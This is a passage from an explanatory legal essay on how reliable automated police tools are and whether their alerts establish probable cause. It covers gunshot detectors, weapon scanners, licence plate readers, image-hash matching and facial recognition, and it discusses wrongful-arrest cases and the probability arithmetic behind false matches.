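alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as noise)

False alarms count as alerts, so they raise the score. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and five wrongly dismissed shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts for fireworks would have raised it to 90%. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* criticizes this incentive to send too many alerts.

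Results vary widely in other cities. San Jose, California, publishes accuracy figures for sensors from a different company, Flock Safety. According to Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024), police there confirmed 50% of the first 123 alerts as gunfire and 34% as false. After Flock recalibrated the sensors, the figures were 81% and 7%, which made an alert much stronger evidence of gunfire. In Kansas City, ShotSpotter alerts were 15% more likely than 911 calls to be classified as unfounded, according to the National Institute of Justice. Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice (2025) could not make that comparison in Fayetteville, North Carolina, because the data it had did not show whether officers confirmed the shots.

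*FY21*, a report by Mares, Murphy and Maier on a federally funded expansion of ShotSpotter in St. Louis, is the most favorable recent evaluation. It concludes that the system produces few false positives and is more likely to miss gunfire than to report gunfire that didn't happen. Murphy and Maier work for the police department that uses the system. The report's data also show that a real gunshot reveals little about what happened. From 2021 to September 2025, the report counts about 55,000 shooting incidents in the areas with sensors, and about one recorded firearm assault for every 16 of them. Police records contain little about most of the rest, and gun arrests did not rise in proportion to the shell casings that officers collected.

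### From the shot to the person nearby

Chicago's records give a rough idea of how often a person police stop after an alert has a gun. Officers documented at least one stop after 1,056 of the alerts, and stopped 1,740 people in all. They patted someone down after 825 of those 1,056 alerts and recovered a gun after 152, or 14% of the 1,056. If each of the 152 involved one armed person, about 9% of the people stopped had a gun. The records are incomplete, since officers logged some stops under other numbers. Officers also chose whom to stop, so the 9% reflects whatever else made them suspicious as well as the alert.

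Courts have mostly considered whether an alert justifies a stop, which requires only reasonable suspicion. The leading federal case began in Peoria, Illinois, at 4:40 a.m. on July 29, 2018. Officer Travis Ellefritz was driving toward the site of two ShotSpotter alerts when a dispatcher relayed a 911 caller's report of several cars leaving and a man running away. About five minutes after the first alert, Ellefritz stopped a car coming up the dead-end street where the shots had been fired. The driver consented to a search, and Ellefritz found a handgun under the seat of Terrill Rickmon, a passenger with a felony record.

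In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), Judge Flaum upheld the stop for a federal appeals court. He compared the system to an anonymous tipster and doubted that a single alert would amount to reasonable suspicion, but he found that the 911 reports had corroborated this one. The danger of gunfire, the short distance, the empty road and the officer's knowledge of earlier shootings nearby also supported the stop. Peoria's police had no record of how often the alerts were wrong, but Flaum did not rule on the system's reliability because Rickmon had not pressed that point.

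A ShotSpotter alert is only partly comparable to a tip. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found him easily, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that they had no reason to trust the claim about the gun. A ShotSpotter alert, by contrast, may be good evidence of a crime but doesn't describe anyone.

Chief Judge Wood, who had written the opinion about the drug dog Lex, dissented for that reason. She wrote that the only thing that set Rickmon's car apart was "that it existed". The 911 caller had described a man on foot, the gunman could have gone into a house, and people drive to early shifts at that hour. Ellefritz admitted that he would have stopped any car on the street. Nobody accused Rickmon of firing the shots, and he had a bullet wound in his leg.

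The Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered stronger facts in May 2026. At about 2 a.m. one night in 2019, a Pittsburgh officer received alerts for five shots near a house on Hoffman Street. The second alert came when he was a block or two away. He found Jamar Foster and a woman in a parked car with its headlights on, and nobody else on the street. Foster got out and walked toward a house, and the officer ordered him back. Justice Dougherty (2026), in *Commonwealth v. Foster*, upheld the stop because of the alerts, the officer's quick arrival, the otherwise empty street and the couple's evasive behavior. He conceded that perhaps no single factor would have been enough.

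Dissenting in *Commonwealth v. Foster* (2026), Justice Donohue assumed the alerts were right and asked what connected Foster to the shots. She reasoned that someone standing alone in an empty field just after a gunshot very likely fired it, but that the same inference about one person in a concert crowd would be very weak. Hoffman Street was in between. The officer testified that ShotSpotter's locations were accurate to within 80 to 100 feet. A circle with a 100-foot radius covers almost three-quarters of an acre, which in a dense neighborhood includes many houses. ShotSpotter also took 30 to 45 seconds to send an alert, and at least 40 seconds had passed since the last shot. That was long enough for a gunman to leave, or for Foster to drive up and park.

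The police complaint, which neither justice could consider, shows that the alerts were correct and that the gun was in the car. It belonged to the woman, who said she had fired it by accident. Foster's convictions were for drunk driving and driving on a suspended license. So even with a correct alert and only two people at the scene, police could not tell from the alert which of them had fired.

The faster officers arrive, the stronger the connection between a shot and the people at the scene. The New York City Comptroller found that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average in June 2023, 1 minute 38 seconds faster than they reached outdoor shootings reported to 911. That may save a wounded person's life, and Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024) accuse the auditors of ignoring this benefit in *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions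 on ShotSpotter*. Bratton and Morial sit on the company's board, and Clark runs it. But nearly four minutes still gives the person who fired plenty of time to leave.

Courts in Wisconsin and Washington, D.C., have also upheld stops where officers arrived quickly and found only one person. Like Pennsylvania's, the Wisconsin Supreme Court (2022) relied on all the circumstances together. *Bang!*, a law review article, argues that judges tend to defer to the police when the stop was brief and the officer's hunch proved correct. Stops that turn up nothing, like most of those in Chicago, rarely come before a judge. Fraerman (2024), in *Relying on Unreliable Tech*, argues that the Fourth Amendment gives defendants no meaningful way to challenge the reliability of such tools, and that courts should suppress evidence produced by unreliable ones.

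Some Chicago officers used alerts in a still weaker way, by citing how common they were in the area. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found this in ten of a sample of 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter without a matching alert number. In one stop, a man had sworn at officers and made a rude gesture. They saw something heavy in his pocket, suspected a gun partly because of the "many Shot Spotter alerts" nearby, and patted him down. He had no weapon. Those alerts gave no information about him, and any false ones made the neighborhood look more dangerous than it was.

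### Weapon scanners

When a scanner at an entrance gives an alert, it is clear who set it off but not whether that person is carrying a weapon. In the summer of 2024, New York police tested scanners made by Evolv Technology at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The machines use electromagnetic fields and software to distinguish weapons from phones and keys. Police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns.

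The scanners therefore gave 130 alerts, and the PPV for any knife was 12/130, or 9%. The PPV for guns was zero, although by the rule of thumb for tests that find nothing, the true figure could be as high as about 2%. The police did not say how many of the knives were illegal to carry, so the PPV for a crime may be below 9%. The false-positive rate was 4.3%, and if the scanners missed no knives, an alert multiplied the odds that a rider had one by about 23. Most alerts were wrong because so few riders had knives.

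Making the scanners more sensitive would not help. The Federal Trade Commission sued Evolv over its advertising in November 2024. The agency described a school where a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. After officials raised the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate rose to 50%.

New York did not need probable cause to act on the alerts. In 2006 a federal appeals court allowed random bag searches in the subway because they were meant to prevent terrorism and passengers could refuse and leave. A police officer scanning people on an ordinary sidewalk could not rely on that justification. An alert with a PPV of 9% would fall short of nearly every proposed threshold for probable cause, so the officer would need other evidence before searching.

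Cameras that scan for guns create a different risk, because armed officers may arrive before anyone has looked closely at the object. Taki Allen, the student with the bag of chips, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. According to Route Fifty, officers drew their guns and forced him to his knees.

Omnilert's software flagged an image, and the school district's security office reviewed it, saw no weapon and canceled the alert. But the principal, who had also received the alert, did not realize it had been canceled. In a letter to families, she explained that she had contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for help. The reviewers had correctly rejected the image, but their cancellation did not stop the alert from being passed on, and patrol officers received a report of a student with a gun.

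The officers who drew their weapons may well have acted lawfully, since police can usually rely on a report from an identified person such as a principal. A court looks at what the officers knew. In *Rickmon*, Flaum refused to count a 911 call in the government's favor because the dispatcher had not passed it on. By the same reasoning, a court might not hold a cancellation against officers who had never heard of it. A system can therefore produce an unjustified search even when every officer acts reasonably. To prevent that, the district could have sent alerts to the principal only after the security office had confirmed them.

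### Plate readers

A plate reader photographs a passing car, converts the plate to text and compares it with a "hot list" of stolen cars and wanted people. An alert can be wrong because the camera misread the plate or because the list was out of date. An officer can catch a misreading by looking at the plate, but can learn that the owner has already recovered the car only by calling whoever keeps the list.

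Misreadings can cause a large share of a plate reader's alerts even if it reads most plates correctly. Suppose a million cars pass, of which 100 are on the list. The reader misreads 10% of plates, and one in 2,000 misread plates happens to match a listed number. It correctly flags 90 listed cars and wrongly flags about 50 others, so 36% of its alerts are wrong, although it flags only one unlisted car in 20,000. Police in Vallejo, California, found that misread plates caused more than a third of the alerts in a trial that Jason Potts described in *Police Chief* magazine in 2018.

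In 2009 a plate reader in San Francisco misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's Lexus and matched it to a stolen truck. The officers with the camera could not read the blurry photograph, and they radioed a description of the car. A sergeant then stopped Green without checking the plate. Several officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her before anyone compared the numbers. Department policy required officers to confirm both the plate and the listing before a stop, but each officer had left the check to someone else, much as in Baltimore County. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a jury could find that the sergeant lacked even reasonable suspicion.

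The same error still occurs. In April 2024, police in Toledo, Ohio, stopped Brandon Upchurch after a reader misread one digit of his plate, and a police dog bit him. A different mistake happened in Aurora, Colorado, in August 2020, when officers held Brittney Gilliam and four girls, the youngest six years old, on the ground at gunpoint. The camera had read her plate number correctly, and the list correctly showed the same number for a stolen motorcycle from Montana. Officers could have seen at a glance from the full entry that the state and vehicle type didn't match her car.

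Courts are likely to be more forgiving of an outdated list than of a misread plate, as they were of the recalled warrant in *Herring*. An officer who has confirmed the plate and has no reason to doubt the list has done most of what a court could expect, whereas Green's sergeant could have discovered the mistake by reading the plate.

A correct plate alert identifies a car, not its driver. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy ran the plate of a pickup truck, learned that the owner's license had been revoked, and stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the stop, reasoning from common sense that a car's owner is often its driver. The Court added that this inference would fail if the officer could see that the driver was a young woman and knew that the owner was a man in his sixties. The inference was enough for a stop, but an arrest for driving without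 a license would require the officer to find out who was driving.

Newer systems produce vaguer matches. The Congressional Research Service describes a tool that lets police search for vehicles by appearance, such as a white pickup with a ladder in the back. A match shows only that a car fits a description that may fit many others. The alert on Grace Knowles's plate was weaker still, because it flagged a travel pattern, and police cannot confirm by phone that a travel pattern is suspicious.

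### Files that match known images

Companies that store email and photographs scan them for images of child sexual abuse. U.S. law does not require them to scan, but they must report what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which forwards the reports to police.

The simplest method uses a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the contents of a file. Identical files always produce the same hash, and changing a single pixel changes it completely. Once a person has identified an illegal image, the company stores its hash and compares the hashes of new files with it. For a common type of hash, the chance that two unrelated files match is about 1 in 340 undecillion (a 39-digit number).

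Even with ten million hashes on the list, the chance that an innocent file matches one by accident is about 3 in 10³². Even if only one file in a billion were illegal, practically every match would still be a true copy of a listed file. The remaining doubt is whether the person who labeled the original image was right. Companies also use looser hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which recognize an image after someone has resized or slightly altered it. These catch more copies, but their matches are less certain.

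A classifier, by contrast, is software that estimates whether a new image shows abuse. Suppose one catches 90% of illegal images and wrongly flags one innocent image in 10,000. If one new image in 100,000 is illegal, about 8% of its alerts are correct. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's system flagged the pictures and the company reported him. Police obtained a warrant for his searches, messages and location history, and the investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. The software had correctly identified a naked child but could not determine from the picture why the father had taken it.

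Automated reports look much less reliable in police figures than the calculated error rates for hashes would suggest. Irish police received 4,192 reports through the American center in 2020, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They confirmed 852 (20%) as abuse material and counted 471 (11%) as false positives. Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports in 2024 and considered 106,353 (52%) relevant under German criminal law. These totals cannot show how often an exact match is right, because they also include looser matches, classifier alerts and user complaints, and because a picture that a company must report in the United States may be legal elsewhere. A magistrate told only that "a provider reported the file" should ask which method flagged it.

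Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police may open a matched file without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so police may generally repeat a private party's search if they learn nothing significant beyond what that party found. But Google's software often matches a file without any employee looking at it.

In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, allowed a detective to open two files that Google had matched without first getting a warrant. The court reasoned that the match made it virtually certain what he would see, and Miller had not rebutted the trial court's finding that the technology was highly reliable. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Nobody at Google had opened Wilson's four attachments, so the agent who opened them learned what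 they showed and used that description to obtain warrants. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, also held that Google's private search did not permit police to look at a matched file without a warrant. It upheld Maher's conviction anyway because the officers had acted in good faith.

The dispute is almost entirely about who decides, rather than how good the evidence is. Police who need a warrant to open a matched file should have little trouble getting one if they explain how the match works. A warrant for the suspect's home is harder to get, because the match shows only that a file was in an account. Investigators usually trace the account to an internet address, and the address to the household that pays for the connection. Several people may live there, a guest may have used the network, and the person who uploaded the file may have moved. If police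 have a 90% chance of having the right household and it contains three equally likely users, each has a 30% chance of being the uploader, however certain the match. These odds may be enough to search the house for the device, but they are weak grounds for arresting any one of the three.

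## Facial recognition matches and the risk of the wrong person

Unlike a gunshot alert, which leaves police to work out who fired, a face match points to a particular person. A correct match can do much to justify an arrest, but a wrong one sends officers after someone who merely looks like the culprit. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* counts 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after relying on facial recognition. One of them, a Ms. Williams, lost her job because of the arrest. After prosecutors dropped the last charges against her, the authorities released her in mid-December, halfway across the country from her home, with no phone and no money.

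### From a photograph to a list of names

A facial recognition search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that is often a frame from a security camera. Software finds the face and converts it into a template, a list of several hundred numbers. Engineers train the software to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and different templates for pictures of different people. The software then compares the probe's template with that of every face in a database, such as a state's mugshots.

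Comparing one face against a mugshot database is a one-to-many search. A search of ten million mugshots has ten million chances of a false match, whereas a phone checking whether its user is its owner makes only one comparison.

Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software ranks the faces in the database by score to produce a candidate list. If the agency sets a threshold, the list contains only faces that score above it and may be empty. The agency can also ask for a fixed number of faces, such as the 20 with the highest scores, however low those scores are. The software then returns 20 faces even if the culprit is not in the database. An analyst usually reviews the list and either passes one or more names to the detective or reports that nobody looks right.

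Analysts make mistakes too. In 2015 David White and colleagues tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Students made errors on more than half of the lists of adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specially trained examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate but still made many errors.

### What a "93% match" means

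In 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, at the other end of the state. Software had rated his photograph a 93% match for the man in the restaurant's video. That figure is a similarity score on a scale the software company chose, not the probability that Dillon was the man. The company could change the scale so that every 93 became a 99, and the software would return the same faces in the same order.

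To turn a score into a probability, a judge would need to know how often two pictures of the same person score that high, and how often pictures of two different people do. Suppose 90% of same-person pairs score 93 or more, but only one in a million different-person pairs does. The likelihood ratio is then 900,000, which is 100,000 times the ratio of 9 for the drug dog at the checkpoint.

But the starting odds are tiny. Suppose the database holds ten million people, there is a 50% chance that the culprit is one of them, and police have no other evidence. Each person in the database then has a one-in-20-million chance of being the culprit. Multiplying those odds by 900,000 gives about 9 to 200, or a 4.3% chance that the person matched is the culprit.

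Counting faces gives the same answer. Ten million comparisons, with one false match per million, put about ten innocent people on the list. The culprit is on the list 45% of the time, because he is in the database half the time and the search then finds him 90% of the time. The average list therefore has 10 wrong faces and 0.45 right ones, and 0.45 out of 10.45 is 4.3%. In general, if the database has N faces, the false-match rate is m, the chance that it includes the culprit is d, and the chance that the search finds him if it does is s, the share of listed candidates who are right is

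d·s / (d·s + N·m)

The size of the database matters a great deal when the other figures stay the same.

| Faces in the database | Innocent people listed, on average | Chance that a listed candidate is the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 82% |
| 1 million | 1 | 31% |
| 10 million | 10 | 4.3% |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.4% |

A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but that cannot make up for the extra false matches. At one false match per million faces, a search of ten million would list about ten wrong people. Even if the database always included the culprit and the search never missed him, only one listed candidate in 11 would be right. Clearview AI, which sells police access to searches of pictures it has collected from the internet, has tens of billions of images. At the same rate, searching them would produce tens of thousands of false matches, so the search would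 be useless without a far stricter threshold.

The 4.3% figure treats everyone on the list as equally likely to be the culprit. This understates how often the top candidate is right, because the culprit's own photograph usually scores highest if it is on the list. If it came first every time the search found it, the top candidate would be right 45% of the time, which is within the range that many scholars and judges would accept as probable cause. In the other 55% of searches, the top candidate is the most similar-looking innocent person among ten million, who may closely resemble the culprit. An unusually high score, or a large gap between the first and second candidates, would help a judge tell these situations apart, but an affidavit that reports only "a match" omits this information.

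### Good software and bad pictures

The false-match rate in the example can vary with the algorithm and the match threshold. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, continually tests algorithms that companies submit. By 2025, the best ones failed to find the right person in about one in 1,000 searches, or fewer, of a database with mugshots of 12 million people. NIST set the threshold so high that only 0.3% of searches for someone who was not in the database returned anyone.

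At those error rates, which require a strict threshold, the best software and clear pictures, more than 99% of listed candidates would be right, given the same 50% chance that the culprit is in the database. The same formula gives 4% for a loose threshold. A judge who does not know the threshold, the software or the quality of the probe image cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Police often have poor pictures of suspects. A mugshot shows a face from the front in good light, while a store camera may show a man from above in a baseball cap. In NIST results from around 2020, one leading algorithm's error rate rose from 0.1% with good mugshots to 9.3% with pictures in which people might be looking away from the camera or partly in shadow.

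In 2025, Maria Cuellar and colleagues tested a facial recognition algorithm on computer-generated faces that they had deliberately degraded. The algorithm missed more correct matches as the pictures got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. But false matches were most common when the pictures were close to their original quality, so blur does not necessarily lead the software to match more innocent people. The researchers concluded that the technology was still much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods.

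Failing to find the culprit leads to wrongful arrests when the agency still wants a name. If a bad image cuts the chance of finding the culprit from 90% to 30%, and the agency lowers the threshold until it again gets ten innocent faces, each listed candidate has about a 1.5% chance of being the culprit. New York detectives went further in 2017, when a search for a man stealing beer from a drugstore returned nothing useful because the image was poor. They thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson and arrested a man from the resulting list.

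False-match rates also differ between groups. In 2019 NIST found that many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two people from some ethnic groups than from others. In one-to-many searches of American mugshots, Black women had the highest rates of false positives, although the differences were much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms. Suppose a tenth of the ten million faces belong to people of the same sex, race and rough age as the person in the probe image, and nearly all false matches come from that tenth. If the false-match rate among them is one in a million, the search lists one innocent person on average, and a candidate has a 31% chance of being the culprit. If the rate is ten in a million, the search lists ten innocent people on average, and the chance falls to 4.3%.

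In the law review article *The Face of Criminality*, Jones uses two early arrests of Black men in Detroit to argue that facial recognition disproportionately harms Black people. Two cases cannot prove that, but the NIST results make it likely wherever police use the less accurate algorithms. Heavier policing can add to the effect by putting more Black people's mugshots in the database.

### The case for using matches as leads

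A list on which each person has a 4% chance of being guilty is still useful to a detective, because it narrows ten million people to about ten, whom police can check in an afternoon. In 2018 police used a face search to identify a gunman who had killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Annapolis, Maryland, and would not give his name.

In 2019 New York's police commissioner, James O'Neill, reported that his detectives had requested 7,024 face searches the previous year, which produced possible matches in 1,851 cases and led to 998 arrests. If all those arrests were of the right person, at least 54% of the possible matches were correct. That is far better than 4%, presumably because analysts discarded most of the bad candidates and because people who commit robberies and thefts are often in the database from earlier arrests. The figure is rough, since an arrest does not prove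 guilt and O'Neill did not say how many of the other matches were wrong. Still, it shows why police value the tool, and known wrongful arrests are few compared with searches.

Police leaders and the companies mostly agree that a match is only a lead. T.K. Waters, the sheriff in Jacksonville, Florida, has said that if an officer offered a face match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office", according to the lawsuit Dillon later filed, quoted in News From The States. Clearview tells investigators in its reports not to rely solely on its results for an arrest, according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*. Hoodline's *Cleveland cops go all in on face scans* (2026) reports that Ohio police ran 975 searches for about 158 departments in roughly six months, and that the company warns in its contract that it cannot guarantee the product.

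Detectives do not always follow these rules. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a face match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. One of the more recent cases comes from Sheriff Waters's own office. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes the wrongful arrest of a 38-year-old man the story calls Nick. The arrest cost him $45,000, and a court ordered him separated from his daughter. A judge later ordered the record of his arrest expunged, but a police report that should have been erased remained.

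### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, in federal court for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

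Osorio's complaint alleges that Kilmer relied solely on a face match and did not adequately verify who the man at the bank was. It also alleges that the Florence department's policy allows face recognition to generate leads but not to establish a suspect's identity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and has claimed qualified immunity, arguing that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

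Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime, and he denied Kilmer immunity at this stage. A warrant usually protects the officer who acts on it, but not an officer who got it by misleading the magistrate, as under the *Franks* rule. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that a magistrate would have refused Kilmer's arrest warrant if Kilmer had fully explained why he believed Osorio was the man at the bank.

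The ruling came before either side had gathered evidence, so the judge had to assume the complaint was true. Kilmer may yet show that he had other grounds for suspicion. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, also generally discourages trial judges from granting immunity this early. Other judges are free to disagree with Meredith, since a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts.

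The department's policy helps Osorio only indirectly. An officer who breaks a local rule does not automatically violate the Fourth Amendment, and a city could not weaken the amendment by writing a looser rule. But the policy is good evidence that a reasonable detective in Florence would have known that a match needed support, which makes it harder for Kilmer to argue that he could not have known.

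Meredith's test requires some support for a match, regardless of how accurate the match was. A search under NIST's best conditions might therefore be right 99% of the time and still be "uncorroborated", while a court would accept a dog's alert that is right 59.5% of the time. But an officer who knows neither the threshold nor the error rate has no basis for believing that his search was one of the accurate ones. The software also compared only faces. At best, it could show that Osorio had presented the check, and a magistrate would still need some reason to think he knew it was fraudulent.

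### When a witness agrees with the software

Porcha Woodruff was also wrongly arrested after a face match, but her suit failed. In January 2023 a man in Detroit reported that he had been robbed and carjacked. Police ran a facial recognition search on video from a gas station, and it led them to Woodruff's 2015 mugshot. A detective put the mugshot in a six-photo lineup, and the victim picked it. Officers arrested Woodruff in February, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for about 11 hours. Prosecutors dropped the case the next month.

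She sued the detective, LaShauntia Oliver, and in 2025 a federal judge ruled for Oliver without a trial. Michigan is also in the Sixth Circuit, where an eyewitness's identification generally establishes probable cause unless police have reason to think the witness lied or made a mistake. Oliver had the victim's identification, whereas Osorio's complaint describes a match with no other evidence to support it.

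The question is whether the witness's choice of Woodruff's photograph counts as corroboration, since a face search had put it in the lineup. In a brief supporting Woodruff, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive, and that an identification supports probable cause only if it is reliable.

Suppose a suspect has a 20% chance of being guilty before a six-person photo lineup, and a witness who sees the real culprit's picture picks it half the time. If police suspected him because of a tip that had nothing to do with his appearance, and he is innocent, he looks no more like the culprit than the other five people do. Say the witness then picks him 5% of the time. A pick is 10 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent (a likelihood ratio of 10), so it raises the chance that he is guilty from 20% to 71%.

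Now suppose the suspect is in the lineup because software searched ten million faces for the one most like the culprit's. If he is innocent, he is the only look-alike among the six people, so the witness might pick him 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio then falls to about 1.7, and a pick raises the chance that he is guilty only from 20% to 29%.

These percentages are invented, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. The witness and the software can make the same mistake for the same reason, like the two drug dogs that both react to a lingering smell. The witness's identification still adds some evidence, because he saw the culprit in person and the software had only a video frame. But it adds less than it would after an ordinary tip, and a magistrate who does not know about the facial recognition search will overestimate its value.

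Police could recover some of the lost value by choosing the other five photographs from the same candidate list, so that everyone in the lineup resembles the culprit about equally. That would make the witness's task harder, and he would probably miss more guilty suspects. Police could also look for evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as a fingerprint, a phone's location, or the stolen car in the suspect's driveway.

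### What a simple check would have shown

In several of the known wrongful arrests, police already had such evidence, or could have obtained it in a few hours, and it pointed to someone else.

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in Dillon's case alleges that the officer who swore out the warrant application knew several things he did not tell the magistrate: the probe image was poor; a query of plate-reader records had indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in Duval County, where Jacksonville Beach is, on the days around the incident; the suspect was supposedly a "regular" at a restaurant some 300 miles from Dillon's home; and Dillon had vehemently denied the crime and had distinctive features that the suspect lacked. The plate records alone are weak evidence, since cameras miss cars and Dillon could have borrowed one. But a regular at a restaurant is unlikely to live 300 miles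 away, and Dillon's driver's license was enough to check where he lived.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 after a facial recognition search connected her to bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Her lawyer obtained bank records showing that she was in Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away, when the crimes occurred. Prosecutors dismissed the case on Christmas Eve. Police could have asked for the same records before they sought a warrant.

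Sometimes looking at the suspect is enough to show that a match is wrong. Michael Oliver, one of the two Detroit men whose cases Jones discusses, had tattoos on his arms, and the thief in the video had none. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's software matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned, and a police officer named Jager arrested Killinger even though he produced identification. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on such software required corroboration, that there had been none, and that the arrest should never have happened.

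Such checks can be added to the earlier arithmetic. Suppose the top candidate has a 45% chance of being guilty, and police then find that he lives more than 300 miles from the scene. If only 2% of people who commit such crimes live that far away, and 50% of innocent candidates from a statewide database do, the likelihood ratio is 0.04, and his chance of being guilty falls to about 3%. This check is especially useful with a large database, because most innocent look-alikes in it will live far from the crime.

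### What police must tell the judge

A magistrate can ask about the probe image or the suspect's address only if the affidavit discloses the face search. In Cleveland, detectives investigating the murder of Blake Story thought a man in other video footage looked like the killer. They sent that footage to a regional intelligence center, which ran it through Clearview. The search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. The ACLU of Ohio also reports that police later testified that the search had produced "multiple photos of multiple people".

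The affidavit for a warrant to search Tolbert's home indicated that the center had identified him as a suspect but did not mention face recognition. Police searched the house, found evidence, and charged him with murder.

In January 2025 Judge Richard McMonagle suppressed that evidence. He compared the match to an anonymous tip, which is not enough for probable cause by itself, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. He also found that the affidavit was misleading and relied on inadmissible evidence. The inadmissibility is a weak reason after *Brinegar*, which lets officers rely on evidence that is inadmissible at trial. The comparison with a tip is better, since a face match, like the anonymous letter in *Gates*, could become enough for probable cause once police corroborated it.

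An Ohio appeals court reversed McMonagle's ruling in September 2025 and sent the case back. The trial court suppressed the evidence a second time, and prosecutors appealed again. In April 2026 the NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers, and the ACLU filed a brief focused on the affidavit. They argued that the detective had intentionally or recklessly made false statements, which would defeat both the warrant and the good-faith exception. They also argued that he had presented his own undisclosed inference as fact.

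That argument is strong because the case against Tolbert had two uncertain steps. The man in the second video had to be the killer, and he had to be Tolbert. If the first was 60% likely and the second 50%, the chance that Tolbert was the killer was 30%. Even perfect software could not have raised that chance above 60%. A magistrate who read that an intelligence center had identified Tolbert would not have known that either step was in doubt.

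Police do not have to describe every investigative step in an affidavit. If a detective uses a facial recognition match only to find a suspect and then builds the case on fingerprints and phone records, leaving out the match arguably does little harm. The omission matters when the match is the main evidence, or when the other evidence depends on it, as Woodruff's lineup did. *Osorio* and the *Franks* rule both lead to the same test, which is whether a magistrate who knew about the facial recognition search would still have found probable cause.

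As in Cleveland, police in Maryland kept a face search from a court, the ACLU of Georgia reports. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how a police report can replace an automated identification with a phrase about reviewing footage and "subsequent investigation". The file the defense sees may contain only the evidence police found afterward, so a defendant who does not know that software identified him cannot argue that it was wrong.

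### What the defense can see

Courts have disagreed about how much more a defendant may learn once he knows about the search. Willie Allen Lynch was convicted of selling $50 worth of crack cocaine to undercover officers in Jacksonville, who had photographed the seller with a phone. A face search returned Lynch and several other people, but prosecutors did not give his lawyer the other people's photographs. In 2018 a Florida appeals court upheld the conviction because Lynch could not show that any of them resembled the dealer. He could hardly have shown that without the photographs.

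A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite approach in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). Police investigating an armed robbery sent a video image to New York's police department, which returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked his photograph. The court held that he was entitled to information about the search, including the software's identity and error rates, the original and edited probe images, and the candidate list. It thought the technology was too new for anyone to know whether this material would help him without seeing it. In June 2026, in *State v. Miles*, New Jersey's Supreme Court distinguished between what prosecutors must disclose about such searches and what they need not.

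The records of the particular search are more useful for deciding probable cause than the program's source code. An expert can measure error rates by running test images through the software, without reading its code. The expert can also use the probe image, any edits, the threshold and the scores to repeat the search and see whether the defendant still comes first. The candidate list is the quickest record to understand. A judge who saw that six of the eight photographs in Tolbert's case were not of Tolbert would have known that the software had not identified anyone.

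## Whether a statistical prediction can make suspicion individual

A defendant who obtains the candidate list from a face search can see how it led to his name, but some software would give him nothing to examine. In *Plausible Cause* (2017), the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez imagined a police tool called the Contraband Detector, which names homes likely to contain illegal weapons. When the tool was new, 30% of its alerts were right, and now about 80% are. It displays only an address. It draws on more than 100 variables, and the officers who use it don't know which ones mattered in a given case.

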